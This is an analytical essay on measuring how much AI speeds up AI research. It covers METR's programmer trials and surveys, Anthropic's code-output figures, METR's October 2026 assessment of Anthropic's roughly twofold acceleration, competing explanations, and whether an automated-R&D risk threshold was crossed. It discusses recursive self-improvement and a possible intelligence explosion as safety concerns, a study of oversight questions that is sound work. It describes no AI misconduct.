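Every growth model includes a number for how much AI contributes to research, and the early authors had to guess it. Since 2025, evaluators have tried to measure it, first by timing individual programmers and later by examining an AI company's internal records.

The *labour speed-up* is how much faster researchers work with AI, and the *progress speed-up* is how much faster the capabilities of successive AI systems rise. The labour speed-up is usually larger, because faster researchers still have the same number of chips. In the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, for example, doubling the speed of all research labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast if compute stays fixed. An intelligence explosion depends on the progress speed-up, but most of the evidence is about the labour speed-up.

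### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The most careful measurement of individual work is also one of the oldest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They predicted how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

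Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed changes and found gains of 14–51%. AI can raise such counts without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the time taken to complete tasks they had defined before randomization.

The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

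The slowdown finding is now dated, because the tools came from the first half of 2025. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and all of them knew their projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The more lasting result is that these experienced programmers misjudged the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, even after doing the tasks. This matters because many later estimates rely on people reporting their own speed-up.

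METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task times by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, and the interval again included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable because the programmers had started to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, partly because the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. If a programmer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the programmer withholds the long task, the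 trial would measure no speed-up. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the measured one, though the trial can't show by how much.

### Faster work and more valuable work

After its trial ran into problems, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

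The two answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. This adds little value despite the speedup, because the display matters so little to the project that the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI. METR considers value the better guide to research progress, though people find it harder to judge than speed.

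Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Becker's programmers were slower with AI at about that time, although they did different work. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

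Surveys inside AI companies have had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because few people took part and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research doubts this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

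### Eight times as much code

Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, but that no model can yet design and develop its successor alone. According to company data, each contributor added 2.5 times as much code per day at the end of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second.

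Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to convert the eightfold rise in code into a labour speed-up. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, then eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83, times the research labour. The result changes surprisingly little with other elasticities.

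| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

An eightfold rise in code output implies an enormous coding speed-up if code is a poor substitute for other research work, because researchers would spend the time they save on that other work. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they would then code for most of the day. If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, code output could at most double, since even instant coding would free only the half of the day spent coding. The eightfold rise therefore seems to rule out fixed proportions, the tightest kind of bottleneck.

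But the calculation assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and it probably isn't. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4. Researchers also generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and some may write more code just because coding has become fun. After the correction for wordiness, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 if AI also helps less with the most important code. But AI presumably helps with some work besides coding. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

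The researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed the exponents 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents and unchanged compute, making labour 2.5 times as fast makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress requires labour to be 3.5 times as fast. A true fourfold labour speed-up would therefore have more than doubled the rate of progress. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or extra labour contributes less to progress than it does in Greenblatt's formula.

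### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Directly measuring how much AI speeds up AI progress requires tracking the models rather than the people who build them. AlphaEvolve and Amazon's automated training runs had already shown that AI can contribute usefully to training, but not how much a whole company gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure that gain.

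METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results, which compare the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

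| Comparison | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate is that the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the last year as it did before. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, and it is uncertain how the results relate to less clearly defined work.

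The scores of newer, unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models' scores also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. The result surprised several specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

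METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in pace, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

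*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is one of the most important for the old dispute about diminishing returns, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the stated grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe the kinds of evidence they covered. Its judgement is more credible because it took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how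 to interpret much of it. Without METR's judgement, the index still makes some acceleration likely, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

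1. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. When software supplies half of the original progress, it has to improve three times as fast, and when it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
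2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments grows as before, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The labour speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so after several months it may be about 10.

A graph of capability can show a steady line even while AI's contribution to research is growing rapidly. Suppose that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, the central estimate of Davidson and Houlden, and that efficiency used to double once a year. Research effort then had to double 0.83 times a year. To keep efficiency growing at twice that pace, effort has to double 1.67 times a year, so AI has to multiply research effort by a further 1.8 each year, in addition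 to the usual growth in staff and chips.

Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain and notes that it roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of a speed-up of about 12. Those reports are weak support because programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling and that Anthropic didn't give its researchers unusually large amounts of extra compute.

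### Compute and training methods as other explanations

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more useful, so a company has good reason to buy more of them. With Greenblatt's exponents and a constant price for compute, the most profitable response to K times the labour is K times the research compute. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% to AI labour and 36% to research compute.

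METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because research compute is a different quantity. But Tadepalli infers the additional compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it. Anthropic may have added far fewer chips than the formula implies if chips are scarce or if it needs them to serve customers. The split between AI and compute also depends on what counts as a cause. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so AI could still be responsible for most of the acceleration, with part of its effect coming through compute. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting the effects of a limit on chips, and he argues that it strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

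It also undermines Cotra's tenfold figure. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would need only the same initial labour speed-up, not its square. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the amount of code. So the same doubling of progress is compatible with researchers working three or ten times as fast, depending on how many chips they received.

The blogger nostalgebraist attributes the break in Anthropic's trend to a change in training methods. On this view, Anthropic adopted training focused on reasoning later than OpenAI, which released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The delay would make Anthropic's earlier pace look unusually slow and its later pace unusually fast, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

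Independent evidence also indicates that such training can change a trend. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, since a delay at one company should matter less across the whole field. METR suggests that the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

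Late adoption plausibly explains part of the break, and METR thinks that factors other than AI helped start it. It doesn't explain as well why the fast pace continued for a year, because a company that adopts a known method late should catch up and then slow down, unless the method keeps producing new gains. METR believes that AI is mainly responsible for the pace now, but its reasons are redacted.

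### When Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed

The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, not growth in compute or other inputs, explains the increase.

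In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

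METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra went further and judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

In early November, Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy counts expected acceleration, the company could meet the threshold without AI having already doubled the pace. The announcement is still a notable change from the "well short of" assessment seven months earlier. There is no practical difference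 between 1.97 and 2, and METR's interval is far too wide to show which side of the threshold the company was on.

### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

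If AI writes most of a company's code and the company's progress doesn't speed up, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution to progress. About 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Typing the code may have taken only a small part of the time, and deciding what to build and checking the result may have taken the rest.

A steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If ideas get harder to find, extra help from AI might have kept the pace from falling. Google and Anthropic also use different internal indices, so it's hard to say how far apart the two companies are. Both have a stake in the answer, because it affects regulation and investment.

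In an interview published on 29 November, which The News International reported, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The remark gives a different impression from the October report but doesn't strictly contradict it, since AI could be a major source of the gains without having made them arrive faster than before. The situation may also have changed in the meantime. An interview remark with no figures is weaker evidence than a year of index scores, but it does make it less certain that the October finding still holds.

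### Three patterns that look alike after a year

These disagreements are all about the same bend in a line, which could be the start of several patterns. In a one-time doubling, progress runs at twice the old pace for a limited period and then slows again, as it would if Anthropic had merely caught up on a training method. In a lasting change, the doubled pace continues. In compounding acceleration, each gain makes the next one come faster, so the line keeps getting steeper.

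The table shows hypothetical gains on an index that used to rise by ten points a year. In the compounding case, each half-year brings 1.5 times as many points as the one before.

| Pattern | Total gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| One-time doubling that lasts a year | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Steady doubled pace | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
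| Compounding acceleration | 8 | 20 | 38 | 65 |

METR's data cover about one year since the break. That is enough to distinguish a faster pace from the old one, with fair confidence in the main analysis and less in some of the others. The data can't yet show which of the last three patterns Anthropic is following, because those patterns agree over that first year. Detecting whether the line has steepened within the past year is harder, because it requires fitting a separate slope to each half. Each half has half the time span and half as many models, so the error in a fitted slope is nearly three times as large.

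Even accurate reporting can blur the difference between a single speedup and continued acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's faster period starts in October 2025, so if the doubled pace has held steady since then, Anthropic was already moving that fast a year before the report. If the pace had doubled again since then, METR's trend line would have steepened a second time.

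Progress in the first year of a real feedback loop might also look almost straight on a chart. In the idea-production equation for fully automated research, which Chan and colleagues also use, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by only 15% if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Three doublings raise it by about half, which would be hard to see in a few noisy benchmark scores. The choice of scale can also make a gentle curve look straight.

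Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends mainly on the acceleration compounding, which one year of faster progress doesn't establish.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that return directly. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself, with no further growth in staff or compute, if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual return since the launch of coding agents at about 9% a point, based on reported gains among AI engineers. Over 15 points, a 9% return would make research 3.6 times as productive, compared with about 8 times at the 15% threshold.

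On that estimate, the loop speeds up progress but would weaken if the other inputs stopped growing. The estimate is the nearest thing to a measurement of Yudkowsky's k, but it's rough because it relies on reports of productivity, which may be too high, and averages over a period in which the return seems to have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

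The patterns will be easier to tell apart with more time, because the table's one-time doubling and compounding acceleration differ by 13 points after 18 months and by 35 after two years. Better data on causes would help sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates its compute. Researchers could test Tadepalli's explanation directly with a data series that separated research compute from training compute, which would also narrow the threefold-to-tenfold range for the labour speed-up.
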